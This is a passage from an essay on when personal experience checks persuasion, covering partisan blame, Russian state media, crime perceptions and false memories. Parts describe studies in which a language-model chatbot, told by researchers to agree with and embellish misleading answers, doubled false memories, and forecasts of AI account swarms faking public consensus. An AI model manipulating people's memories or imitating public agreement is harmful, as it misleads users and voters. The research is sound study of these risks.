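A grocery bill shows a shopper what she paid but not why she paid it. Suppose she thinks prices rose 10% and blames the government for four-fifths of the increase, or 8 percentage points. Endless denial could lower her estimate of the increase to 8.4%, but she would still blame the government for 6.7 points. If a story about drought or foreign speculators halved the government's share of the blame, she would blame it for only 4 points. To achieve as much by denial, the government would have to convince her that prices had risen by only 5%, which her receipts make hard to believe.

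Few voters make such calculations, but *How Getting the Facts Right Can Fuel Partisan Motivated Reasoning* (Bisgaard, 2019) found that they separate the facts from the blame in much this way. In four randomized experiments in the United States and Denmark, Bisgaard gave people good or bad news about economic growth. Supporters of different parties changed their views of the national economy in the same way. They then credited their own party for success and blamed others for failure, even when they answered in their own words and the question didn't mention the government's responsibility.

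The participants were reading news about national growth, which nobody experiences directly, so the experiments show what people do with a fact they have accepted but didn't learn from their own lives. *Bias Will Find a Way* (2015), an article in Bisgaard's dissertation *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016), comes closer to testing direct experience. It uses monthly surveys from Britain between 2004 and 2010, before and after the economy collapsed. As supporters of different parties came to agree that conditions had become much worse, they disagreed more about whether the government was responsible. The most committed partisans were surprisingly willing to acknowledge the collapse, and also the most selective in assigning blame. Some respondents had presumably lost jobs or savings by then, though all of them had also heard about the crisis in the news.

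Supporters of rival parties may judge the evidence fairly and still assign blame differently because they have learned different things about who controls the economy. The research described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?* avoided this problem by assigning people to teams at random. People still accepted information more readily when it favoured their own team. Loyalty alone can therefore bias judgement, although the research didn't cover blame for hardship.

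Russian state television gives viewers ready-made explanations of this kind. Rozenas and Denis Stukal, who found almost no sign that Channel One hid bad economic news, also looked at whom it credited and blamed in more than 300,000 news reports. Rozenas tells Stats and Stories that over 17 years the channel attributed about a quarter of all good economic news to Putin, and a share of bad news that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It gave other Russian officials some blame, but more credit. It mostly attributed bad news to outside causes such as global economic forces and foreign governments, especially the US government.

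The Moscow Times' *Putin Stance on Ruble Crisis Echoed by Russian State Media* reports that when the rouble fell in 2014, the television presenter Dmitry Kiselyov listed global economic shifts, the war in Ukraine and Western sanctions among the causes, but not government policy. The article also shows that state television sometimes left out bad news. On 6 October, when the rouble fell to a new low of 40 to the dollar, neither Channel One nor the other main state channel mentioned it in the main evening news.

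During the 2008 financial crisis, Russian channels ignored or played down the trouble at home while reporting bluntly on the turmoil in America, according to The Moscow Times' *Economic Crisis Will Not Be Televised*. An average over 17 years can hide such episodes. They may even fit Rozenas's explanation, because most viewers don't feel a one-day fall in the exchange rate, and many people haven't yet felt the effects of a financial crisis in its first weeks.

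We can't tell from television coverage alone whom viewers blame. In *When the party's over*, a survey experiment in Russia, Sirotkina and Zavadskaya (2020) found that people blamed economic hardship on the government and the parliament, but not on the president. Given Channel One's coverage, we would expect Putin to escape blame. But the economic crisis coincided with the annexation of Crimea, which may have protected his reputation regardless of how television covered the economy, and some people may have been afraid to criticise him. The result also suggests that blaming foreigners didn't fully work, since people still held domestic institutions responsible.

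People also resist explanations whose conclusions they dislike. Bisgaard showed some participants credible arguments that the government was, or was not, responsible for the economy. The arguments did little to reduce partisan bias. People rated the same argument as more or less persuasive depending on whether the economic news had been good or bad. So a government can probably use a story about blame more easily to keep its supporters through a bad year than to win over its opponents. The acceptance limit applies here too, even though the story contradicts nothing people have experienced.

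A persuader may also be competing with an explanation that is true. After the financial crisis, the Danish opposition never quite convinced voters that the government had caused the downturn, according to Aarhus University's *Who do we vote for in times of crisis?* The crisis was global, and many Danes still thought the right-wing parties would handle the economy best. Voters could not have told from their own finances whether the government had caused the downturn, because a recession that began abroad feels much the same as one that began at home.

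In the worst cases, the people blamed are a minority with no control over the economy. *Scapegoating During Crises* discusses why hardship so often leads to hostility towards minorities. One explanation is that crises make people look for someone to blame, and politicians can offer them a persuasive story. According to research the paper cites, a crash in coffee prices did much to bring about the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. A coffee farmer there knew how little his crop was earning, but that would not have protected him from a lie about who was to blame.

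### Memories that change afterwards

The shopper checks a claim that food has become cheaper by comparing today's prices with her memory of earlier ones. If a message can change that memory, she may check honestly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

*Postexperience Advertising Effects on Consumer Memory* (Braun, 1999) studied advertising that people see after trying a product. According to Chicago Booth's *Accentuate the Positive*, participants drank orange juice spiked with salt and vinegar, and those who then watched advertisements for the juice remembered it as tasting good. Braun attributes this to people almost immediately losing track of which impressions came from the drink and which from the advertisement. Over time, the altered memory can influence what they buy.

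This result seems to conflict with Ackerberg's yogurt data, in which advertising mainly affected households that had never bought the product. The difference may arise because yogurt buyers can compare the commercials with each new pot they eat, whereas Braun's participants had only a memory of one drink. If so, beliefs about weekly shopping should be harder for messages to change than beliefs about a recession ten years ago. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

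Chatbots can alter memories through conversation. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a shop. A control group went straight to a memory test. Everyone else first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the shop "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

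Some people answered these questions on a form, and others answered them in a chat with a scripted chatbot. A third group talked with a language model chatbot that the researchers had instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. When someone said there had been a camera, this chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered as real.

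| How people answered the misleading questions | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Did not get them (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| On a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

People who had talked with the agreeable chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group. Over the week, the gap in error rates between the groups narrowed from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group made more mistakes the second time while the chatbot group did not improve.

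People got the same misleading questions from the form and both chatbots, and the scripted chatbot did not have a clearly larger effect than the form. Most of the agreeable chatbot's extra effect therefore seems to have come from its feedback, which confirmed mistakes that people had already made. A chatbot that contradicted something they remembered clearly might have had much less effect.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories*. They showed 200 people photographs, and later showed them either the same photographs or versions that AI had edited, animated or both. People who saw videos made from edited photographs had about twice as many false recollections as people who saw the originals again. A further experiment, *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), tested 180 people's memory of an article. Those who discussed it with a chatbot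 that slipped in false information misremembered more than those who read a misleading summary.

These false memories mostly concern details that made no difference to the participants' lives. The people who watched the robbery video had no stake in how the robbers arrived. The people in the picture experiment were remembering photographs that researchers had shown them, and an article is somebody else's report. A chatbot that can make people remember a car that wasn't in a video can't necessarily make someone who lost her job last year remember keeping it, or change her opinion of the government that was in power.

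Researchers have planted false personal memories without AI. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, which Chan and colleagues describe, about a quarter of participants came to falsely remember getting lost in a shopping mall as children. In a larger replication, 35% did. Across eight studies of planted memories, with 423 participants, 30.4% formed a false memory and another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened. Hellenthal, Howe and Knott (2016) mention thousands of false-memory studies over four decades, some of them on advertising, so the phenomenon is well established.

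In those eight studies, the rate rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included details from the person's own life, the researchers had the person imagine the event, and no photograph was shown. A chatbot that knows its user well could meet all three conditions, and it would not need a convincing fake picture. But people can't go back and check a single childhood afternoon, so their memory of it is easier to change than their beliefs about the price of bread.

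People may also come to rely on AI to remember some things for them. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) imagines a man called Otto, who uses a chatbot as part of his memory. The chatbot reminds him of his favourite museum, which doesn't exist, and shows him a generated photograph of himself there. *Remember You* (2026), a paper on chatbots that imitate the dead, warns that AI systems designed to help people record and recall the past can create false memories by editing, deleting or replacing information. The title of *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a study of AI photo editing, suggests that people may value a picture even when they know it is false.

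The problem in the Otto thought experiment could also arise in ordinary shopping. The shoppers whom Cavallo and colleagues interviewed in Buenos Aires knew roughly what they had just paid but were mostly wrong about what they had paid a year earlier. A shopper who asks an assistant what eggs cost last autumn relies on it for the part of the comparison that people remember worst. If the assistant gave too high a figure, today's price would look good by comparison, and today's receipt would not help her catch the error because she would need an old one.

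### When hardship overwhelms the explanation

Governments sometimes lose support because of a bad economy, so people cannot explain away every experience. Several researchers have looked for the point at which the explanations stop working.

In *The Affective Tipping Point* (2010), David Redlawsk and colleagues simulated an election campaign and varied how much of the information participants saw about their preferred candidate was unwelcome. A small amount of unwelcome information made participants like the candidate more, but a large enough amount lowered their ratings. Participants became more anxious as they approached the point where their ratings fell. The experiment shows that enough contrary information can overcome loyalty. It doesn't show that direct experience is especially effective at doing so, because participants only read about the candidates and had never lived under their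 policies.

*Tides of Disagreement* (Parker-Stephen, 2013) finds that partisans disagree less about real economic conditions when those conditions are extreme. We would expect this from Hoch and Ha's results, because a severe slump is less ambiguous than a mixed year. Severity probably matters more here than repetition. Hoch cites research in which people who were certain of their first preference kept it through further uninformative experience. Being laid off once may therefore do more to correct a mistaken view of the economy than a hundred ordinary shopping trips.

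In Bisgaard's British surveys, partisans came to agree that the economy had collapsed, but over the same period they grew further apart on the government's responsibility. Agreement about the economy is therefore not enough to show that experience overcame the partisan explanations. To show that, a study has to find an effect on how people judged the government.

Americans' political loyalties usually strongly influence their view of the economy. In *Economic perceptions shape attitudes toward the president during times of economic crisis*, Dickerson (2015) compared changes in economic perceptions with changes in presidential approval and found that when the economy was especially poor and slipped into recession, economic attitudes could strongly predict political ones. But recessions also fill the news, so people who kept their jobs and incomes may have changed their minds because of what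 they heard rather than what they experienced.

The evidence from Russia comes closer to separating local conditions from national news. Rosenfeld's *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* combined surveys of more than 67,000 people with regional growth and unemployment figures during a downturn. The main state channels broadcast to the whole country, but some regions suffered more than others. Despite the propaganda, people drew accurate information about the economy from their personal experience and local conditions. Those who believed the media were biased gave this information more weight. Local conditions can include what people hear from neighbours or read in a local newspaper, so this is not a pure measure of direct experience, but national television alone cannot easily explain the regional differences.

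People also gave the information more weight in regions where the ruling party was dominant, because economic performance there was a clearer sign of the party's competence. Where several parties share power, each can blame the others for hardship, so each may lose less support than a dominant party with few local rivals to blame.

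## Beliefs that experience cannot check

Russians in the regions that the downturn hit hardest could compare the television news with conditions around them, but they could not use their own experience to check reports of a foreign war or of what the rest of the country thought of the government.

News researchers have used a similar distinction since the 1970s. Zucker (1978), in *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, called an issue obtrusive if people meet it in daily life and unobtrusive if they know it mainly through the media. He argued that the news influences opinion more when an issue is less obtrusive and has been prominent for less time. In his data, network television news affected public concern about pollution, drug abuse and energy, but not about the cost of living, unemployment or crime.

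This fits the hypothesis, but the data concern which problems people thought important, not what they believed about them. Someone who starts naming energy as the country's biggest problem after a month of reports may not have accepted any claim about its cause. Zucker's sorting of the issues is also debatable, because most people are not victims of crime in a given year, whereas millions of Americans queued for petrol during the 1973–74 shortage.

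Later tests have given Zucker mixed support. People who live with a problem may follow news about it more closely, as a worker might once her factory starts laying people off. Coverage should then affect them more. In 1989 David Demers and colleagues tested this prediction and Zucker's on network news and found more support for the first. The two ideas are compatible, because experience may make the worker pay more attention to a report on unemployment and also make her harder to mislead about it. Researchers who ask people only which problems matter most would detect the extra attention but not the resistance.

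Zucker's other condition, how long an issue has been in the news, concerns salience. Salience is easy to confuse with experience, but people can ignore an issue they live with and closely follow one they have never experienced.

| | People pay close attention | People pay little attention |
|---|---|---|
| They live with it | Prices in Argentina at 25% inflation | Prices in a country with 2% inflation |
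| They know it only from reports | An American president | Universal basic income |

Knowledge from the news can protect a belief from persuasion even without direct experience, as it did with opinions of Trump. Experience offers little protection if people haven't paid attention. News coverage can draw attention to a subject without giving people experience of it. For example, if a neglected treaty becomes front-page news, people may form firm opinions about it within weeks, but they still can't see for themselves whether it works.

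### What daily life leaves untested

Beliefs escape the experience check for different reasons, and some of them escape it only for a time.

| Belief about | Why daily life doesn't test it | Example | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant events | They happen where the hearer isn't | Whether Russia is shelling Kyiv | Witnesses, if the hearer trusts them |
| National totals | Each person sees a tiny part | Whether crime is rising across the country | Statistics, if the hearer trusts them |
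| Invisible or delayed risks | Nobody can see the harm, or it comes years later | Fine particles in the air | Measurement |
| Obscure policies and candidates | Most people have never dealt with them | A county judge | Living with the result of the vote |
| Other people's beliefs | People hear from few others, who may hide their views | Whether the neighbours would join a protest | Secret ballots, anonymous polls, crowds |

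Voters often experience the effects of an obscure policy only after they have decided on it. AI conversations easily moved opinions on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure and on basic income. Low attention could explain both results just as well as lack of experience could. But a voter who is wrong about either policy will find out only after it becomes law, if at all, and even then she may not know whether the policy caused what she sees.

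Beliefs about delayed risks are harder to check, because even a lifetime of experience may be too little. Suppose polluted air raises the yearly chance of dying from 10 in 1,000 to 11. Someone who knows 200 people would expect two deaths a year among them in clean air and 2.2 in dirty air. Chance alone typically moves the count by one or two, so she would need to keep count for about 200 years before the difference stood out. A health ministry with records for a million people could see the difference within a month, if nothing else had changed. This is one reason people in Chinese cities needed published readings to recognise how dangerous the haze was.

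### Crime at home and across the country

Crime allows a better comparison than most subjects because pollsters have asked the same people about crime in their own area and in the country as a whole. In every Gallup poll since 1989, the share of Americans who said crime was rising nationally was at least ten percentage points higher than the share who said it was rising locally. The table shows recent figures, including the peak in perceived local increases from Gallup's *Record-High 56% in U.S. Perceive Local Crime Has Increased* and the results from its *Crime in U.S. Seen as Less Serious for Second Straight Year* (2025).

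| Year | Crime is up in the US | Crime is up in my area | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 78% | 56% | 22 |
| 2024 | 64% | 49% | 15 |
| 2025 | 49% | 30% | 19 |

In November 2026 the national figure fell again, to 46%, the lowest since 2001 (Asher 2026, *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*).

If crime rises sharply in a few big cities one year, most people can truthfully report that it rose nationally but not where they live. But Lopez and Graham (2026) point out in *Perception and Reality* that crime fell in nearly every year between 2005 and 2024, while an average of 69% of Americans said it was rising nationally.

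The average belief about crime has recently moved closer to the truth, partly because Republicans are now less inclined to believe bad news about the country, even as Democrats have become less accurate. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans who thought crime had risen dropped from 90% to 35%, while the share of Democrats who thought so rose from 29% to 45%. Crime was falling throughout, but the president had changed, and The Marshall Project (2025) describes the same reversals under earlier presidents. In all but five of the last 32 surveys, people were less likely to see crime rising if their own party held the White House.

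Lopez and Graham also analysed about 7,500 Gallup interviews from 2009 to 2021 to see what correlated with each belief, holding many other characteristics constant. Their measures included the number of types of crime that someone in the household had suffered in the past year and whether the person approved of the president.

| | Odds of saying US crime is up | Odds of saying local crime is up | Odds of fearing to walk nearby at night |
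|---|---|---|---|
| Each further type of crime suffered | About 30% higher | 56% higher | 51% higher |
| Approves of the president | 55% lower | 36% lower | No clear link |

(These are changes in odds, not in percentages of people. If half of a group says local crime is up, raising the odds by 56% brings the share to 61%.)

Being a victim of crime is more strongly correlated with people's judgements of crime in their neighbourhood, and politics with their judgements of crime in the country. We would expect this pattern if direct experience checks people's beliefs, but these are only correlations, and some people may approve of the president because they think crime is down. Politics is also somewhat correlated with beliefs about people's own area, which they learn about partly from neighbours and local news.

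*What Midterm Voters Said About Crime* (Asher, 2026) analysed a survey of 113,000 people around the 2026 midterms about how big a problem crime was in different places. Very few people called it a major problem in their own community, but most called it one in big cities. People in ageing farming areas were among the least worried about their own communities and the most worried about cities, although only 625 of them took part. The share of Democrats who saw big-city crime as a major problem was higher in states with higher murder rates, while among Republicans it was high whatever the state's murder rate.

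### Relatives under bombardment

In the first days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Mikhail Katsurin, who owns restaurants in Kyiv, rang his father in the Nizhny Novgorod region of Russia to say that the family was looking for somewhere safe. His father, who got his news from television, told him that nobody was bombing them and that Russia was saving Russian speakers from Nazis. Katsurin is a Russian speaker himself. His mother was in Berdyansk, hiding in her bathroom from explosions, but telling his father this didn't persuade him either.

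Meduza's *‘The TV is winning’* (2022) and The Japan Times (2022) report several such conversations. Valentyna Kremyr, whose son had spent days in a bomb shelter in Bucha, sent her brother in Siberia photographs of mangled tanks and a destroyed building. He replied that the website was fake and that the Ukrainian army was doing the damage.

Katsurin experienced the bombing directly, but his father heard about it from him, as alternative information. The father had every reason to trust his son, so in the weighted-average model the son's account should have counted heavily. It may have counted for less partly because Russian television had already told the father what kind of country his son was living in. Direct experience also has limits, since someone in a cellar in Kyiv knows that there are explosions but can't see who fired or what they were aiming at. Some relatives accepted that there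 were explosions but insisted that Russia was hitting only military sites.

Even people who had lived through shelling could fit it into the official story, and in one family an injury made the propaganda more convincing. Maria Chumak's parents and sister stayed in Russian-controlled Donetsk after 2014. In 2014 shrapnel hit her father in the leg, and in 2015 a shell hit the house he was building. The family blamed Ukrainian troops, though Chumak says they had no evidence. When she sent her sister videos of the bombing of Kharkiv, her sister answered that these were the same Nazis who had injured their father.

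Journalists look for striking cases, so these stories can't show how common such disbelief was. Good Authority's *Is Russia’s wartime propaganda more powerful than family bonds?* reports an online survey of 1,880 Ukrainians in April 2022. Nearly half of the respondents had a relative in Russia, and 534 described discussing the war with their closest relative there.

| Effect on the relative's belief in Russian propaganda | Share of respondents |
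|---|---|
| Believes it more | 8% |
| No effect | 54% |
| Believes it a little less | 22% |
| Believes it a lot less | 16% |

So testimony persuaded more relatives than the newspaper stories would suggest, but it did not persuade most of them, even though it came from a family member in a country under attack. Among the 228 people who were still talking to their relatives about the war, 59% saw some movement away from the propaganda. That may be because persistence works, or because people stop calling relatives who won't listen. The survey also records what Ukrainians thought their relatives believed, and some relatives may have softened their words to end an argument.

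Katsurin called again and talked with his father for almost an hour. He convinced him that Russia was firing on residential buildings, helped later by photographs of his mother in the bathroom. His father still blamed America for much of the war.

### What people think others believe

A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. Nobody can observe the opinion of a whole public. A person hears from perhaps a few dozen others, mostly people like herself. Talking with them gives her direct experience only of what they say, and they may hide their views where speaking is risky.

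Mistakes of this kind can change what people do even when their own opinions stay the same. In Kuran's example of the hundred opponents of a government, each one waits for a certain number of others to act, so anyone who underestimates how many will act stays at home. A voter may abandon a small party she prefers because she thinks nobody else will vote for it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most of the young married men they surveyed in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, thought women should be free to work outside the home but underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied for jobs outside the home.

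A survey experiment in China in the summer of 2018 tested whether propaganda works in this way. Researchers showed some of 895 internet users one of four real pieces of state propaganda, and showed the rest nothing. The pieces were a video about the country's recent achievements and three articles, one praising the space programme, one describing China as the world's largest democracy, and one celebrating the worldwide popularity of a book by Xi Jinping. Everyone gave their own views of the government, then estimated how an average person would answer. Those who had seen propaganda had to imagine that this person had seen it too. The figures below are percentage points.

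| | Effect on own answer | Effect on estimate of an average person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the government | +3.9 | +9.2 |
| Government's ability to keep the country stable | No clear change | +6.7 |
| Willingness to protest | No clear change | Fell |

People in the control group rated the average person as less supportive of the government than themselves. Perhaps some were attributing to others criticism they didn't want to admit was their own. Propaganda closed most of this gap by raising people's estimates of how much others supported the government.

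The experiment is less conclusive about protest. Overall, the propaganda did not reduce people's willingness to take part. The researchers' statistical analysis suggests that it lowered willingness by making others seem less likely to join, and that two of the articles, on the space programme and on Xi's book, also raised willingness directly, leaving a total effect near zero. But people stated their own willingness before they estimated anyone else's, and the analysis assumes that nothing else influenced both answers. Because of how the questions were worded, participants were also guessing how propaganda would affect someone who had just seen it, so the results show that people expect it to work on others. Participants may not have changed their beliefs about what the country already thought, although in China the difference may be small because most people see state media anyway.

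People sometimes become less likely to join a protest when they expect a larger crowd. Before a pro-democracy march in Hong Kong in 2016, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many of their fellow students planned to go. Those who learned that more planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, presumably because the march seemed likely to succeed without them. A government that exaggerated its own popularity could therefore bring some opponents onto the streets, at least where a single protester runs little risk.

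### AI accounts that imitate agreement

In the weighted-average model, a shopper who hears the same false claim from many sources she thinks are unconnected will eventually believe it over her own receipts. Fake accounts are even better suited to changing second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people think. The shopper can doubt a fake account's report of low prices, but an account that only gives an opinion looks like part of the public whose opinion she is trying to estimate.

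Suppose 40 people comment on a news story and split evenly. Someone then adds 20 automated accounts that each post one comment for the same side, making the count 40 to 20. A reader who treats the discussion as a sample of public opinion will conclude that two-thirds of people agree with that side. This happens even if the new accounts offer no good argument and change no one's mind in the discussion.

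AI makes such accounts cheaper and harder to recognise, because each can write in its own style and respond to what others write. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of groups of AI agents that work together and adapt to the people around them, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) considers the risks for Africa. The 2025 paper is a forecast, and it states that the swarms' eventual effect is not predetermined. It doesn't measure any change in what people believe their population's opinion is.

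The demonstrated effects are narrower. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents joined groups of people who were settling on shared conventions. The agents were not leaders or mediators, yet they changed which conventions the groups adopted and how strongly the members agreed. Their influence rose and fell as their share of the group increased, and people resisted contributions that they thought came from an AI. So someone running AI accounts couldn't assume that doubling their number would double their effect, and would have reason to hide that they were AI. People can also give up a convention more easily than a political opinion, because a convention is useful only if others share it.

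An assistant may also be able to change a second-order belief by itself. In the pilot by Velez and colleagues, an assistant changed beliefs about what scientists think of social media. But scientists are a small profession, so the result may not extend to beliefs about what ordinary people think.

Fake accounts still have to get noticed, and the covert networks that OpenAI first reported mostly weren't. But fake accounts don't need replies, because a discussion full of invented people could mislead someone who only reads it.

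### Whether fabricated video counts as seeing for oneself

Someone who watches a video directly experiences only a screen, and whether the pictures show something that happened depends on who made them. Video is therefore a report, even though watching it seems like seeing the event firsthand. Viewers may or may not treat it as one.

The cases of the Ukrainian relatives suggest that people can dismiss even genuine footage when they have a reason to. Chumak sent her sister security camera recordings, films of explosions and photographs of shelled playgrounds, and her sister called all of it fake. The pictures that helped with Katsurin's father showed his former wife. Katsurin thinks they helped because his father couldn't disbelieve someone he knew personally. If so, knowing her mattered more than the photographic evidence.

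Experiments also suggest that video is not much more persuasive than other formats. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger found that Americans were about as likely to believe a fabricated video of a political scandal as the same scandal in text or audio. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared political videos with written versions and found that people were more inclined to believe what they saw on video, but that video changed their attitudes only slightly more than text did. Both studies predate today's video generators, so they may understate the effect of current fakes, although viewers have also had more time to learn that such fakes exist.

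Memory may be easier to manipulate than belief, since videos made from AI-edited photographs gave people false memories. A viewer who doubts a fabricated film today might remember the scene a year later but forget the doubt, much as people in the sleeper effect forget a message's source. But misremembering a photograph is a smaller error than falsely remembering a riot.

If the shopper saw a fake video of empty shelves at her own supermarket, she would learn it was false on her next visit. A fake video of a riot in a foreign capital could go uncorrected for years, so fake video should be most useful to persuaders on the subjects where people are already least able to check their claims.

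### Whether these beliefs matter

Beliefs that experience cannot check are easy to change, but they may be just as easy to change back, which would limit persuaders' power. The AI conversations about British policy lost most of their effect within a year. But the antisemitism that German pupils learned in Nazi schools was still visible in surveys half a century later. A belief picked up in one conversation probably fades because little reinforces it, whereas a school or a television channel can reinforce a belief for years.

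People may also hold such beliefs without acting on them. Mercier and others have argued that much of what people say about remote matters has little effect on how they live. The crime data partly support this. Approval of the president was correlated with beliefs about crime in the country but not with fear of walking near home at night, which is more closely tied to behavior. In November 2026, when 46% of Americans thought crime was rising, only about 3% of midterm voters called it the most important issue. Some of the Republicans who changed their answer after 2024 may have been expressing support for their party more than describing the country.

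Rival persuaders are another protection. If one campaign tells voters that the treaty is working, another will usually tell them it isn't, and the two may roughly offset each other. This works for presidential elections but much less well for a contest between two little-known judges, where a chatbot may be the only source a voter consults. It fails where a government removes the rivals. Russia, for example, banned Facebook and Twitter within ten days of invading Ukraine.

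All three objections are weaker when one decision depends on many people's beliefs. If a voter is wrong about a treaty, her own mistake does her almost no harm, so she has little reason to check, but millions of such votes can decide whether the country signs it. The belief also only has to last until the vote. More than a third of the AI's effect in the 2025 British study remained after a month, so most of what a campaign gained in the final days before a referendum would probably last long enough. Rivals would have little time to answer, and a later change of mind might not reverse the result.

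Harm from slow hazards builds up while people are mistaken about them. In China, pollution readings went unpublished for years, which probably caused deaths. Nobody could identify the victims, so their deaths did little to correct survivors' beliefs about pollution.

A government at war may need only that people don't object. In 2003 the American government's main argument for invading Iraq was that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which voters couldn't check for themselves. Inspectors found no stockpiles, but by then the invasion was over. In March 2022 Katsurin set up a website to help Ukrainians talk to their relatives in Russia. He thought that if the 11 million Russians with family in Ukraine each told three others the truth, 33 million people would know it, which could be enough to stop the war.

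Three and a half years later, the war had become direct experience for many Russians. Meduza's *Nearly one in three Russians say they know someone killed fighting* (2025) reports an August poll in which support for peace talks reached 66%, the highest since the invasion. The poll followed a meeting between Putin and Trump in Alaska, which may explain some of the rise. And a Russian who has lost a friend at the front can want peace talks while still believing that Ukraine started the war.
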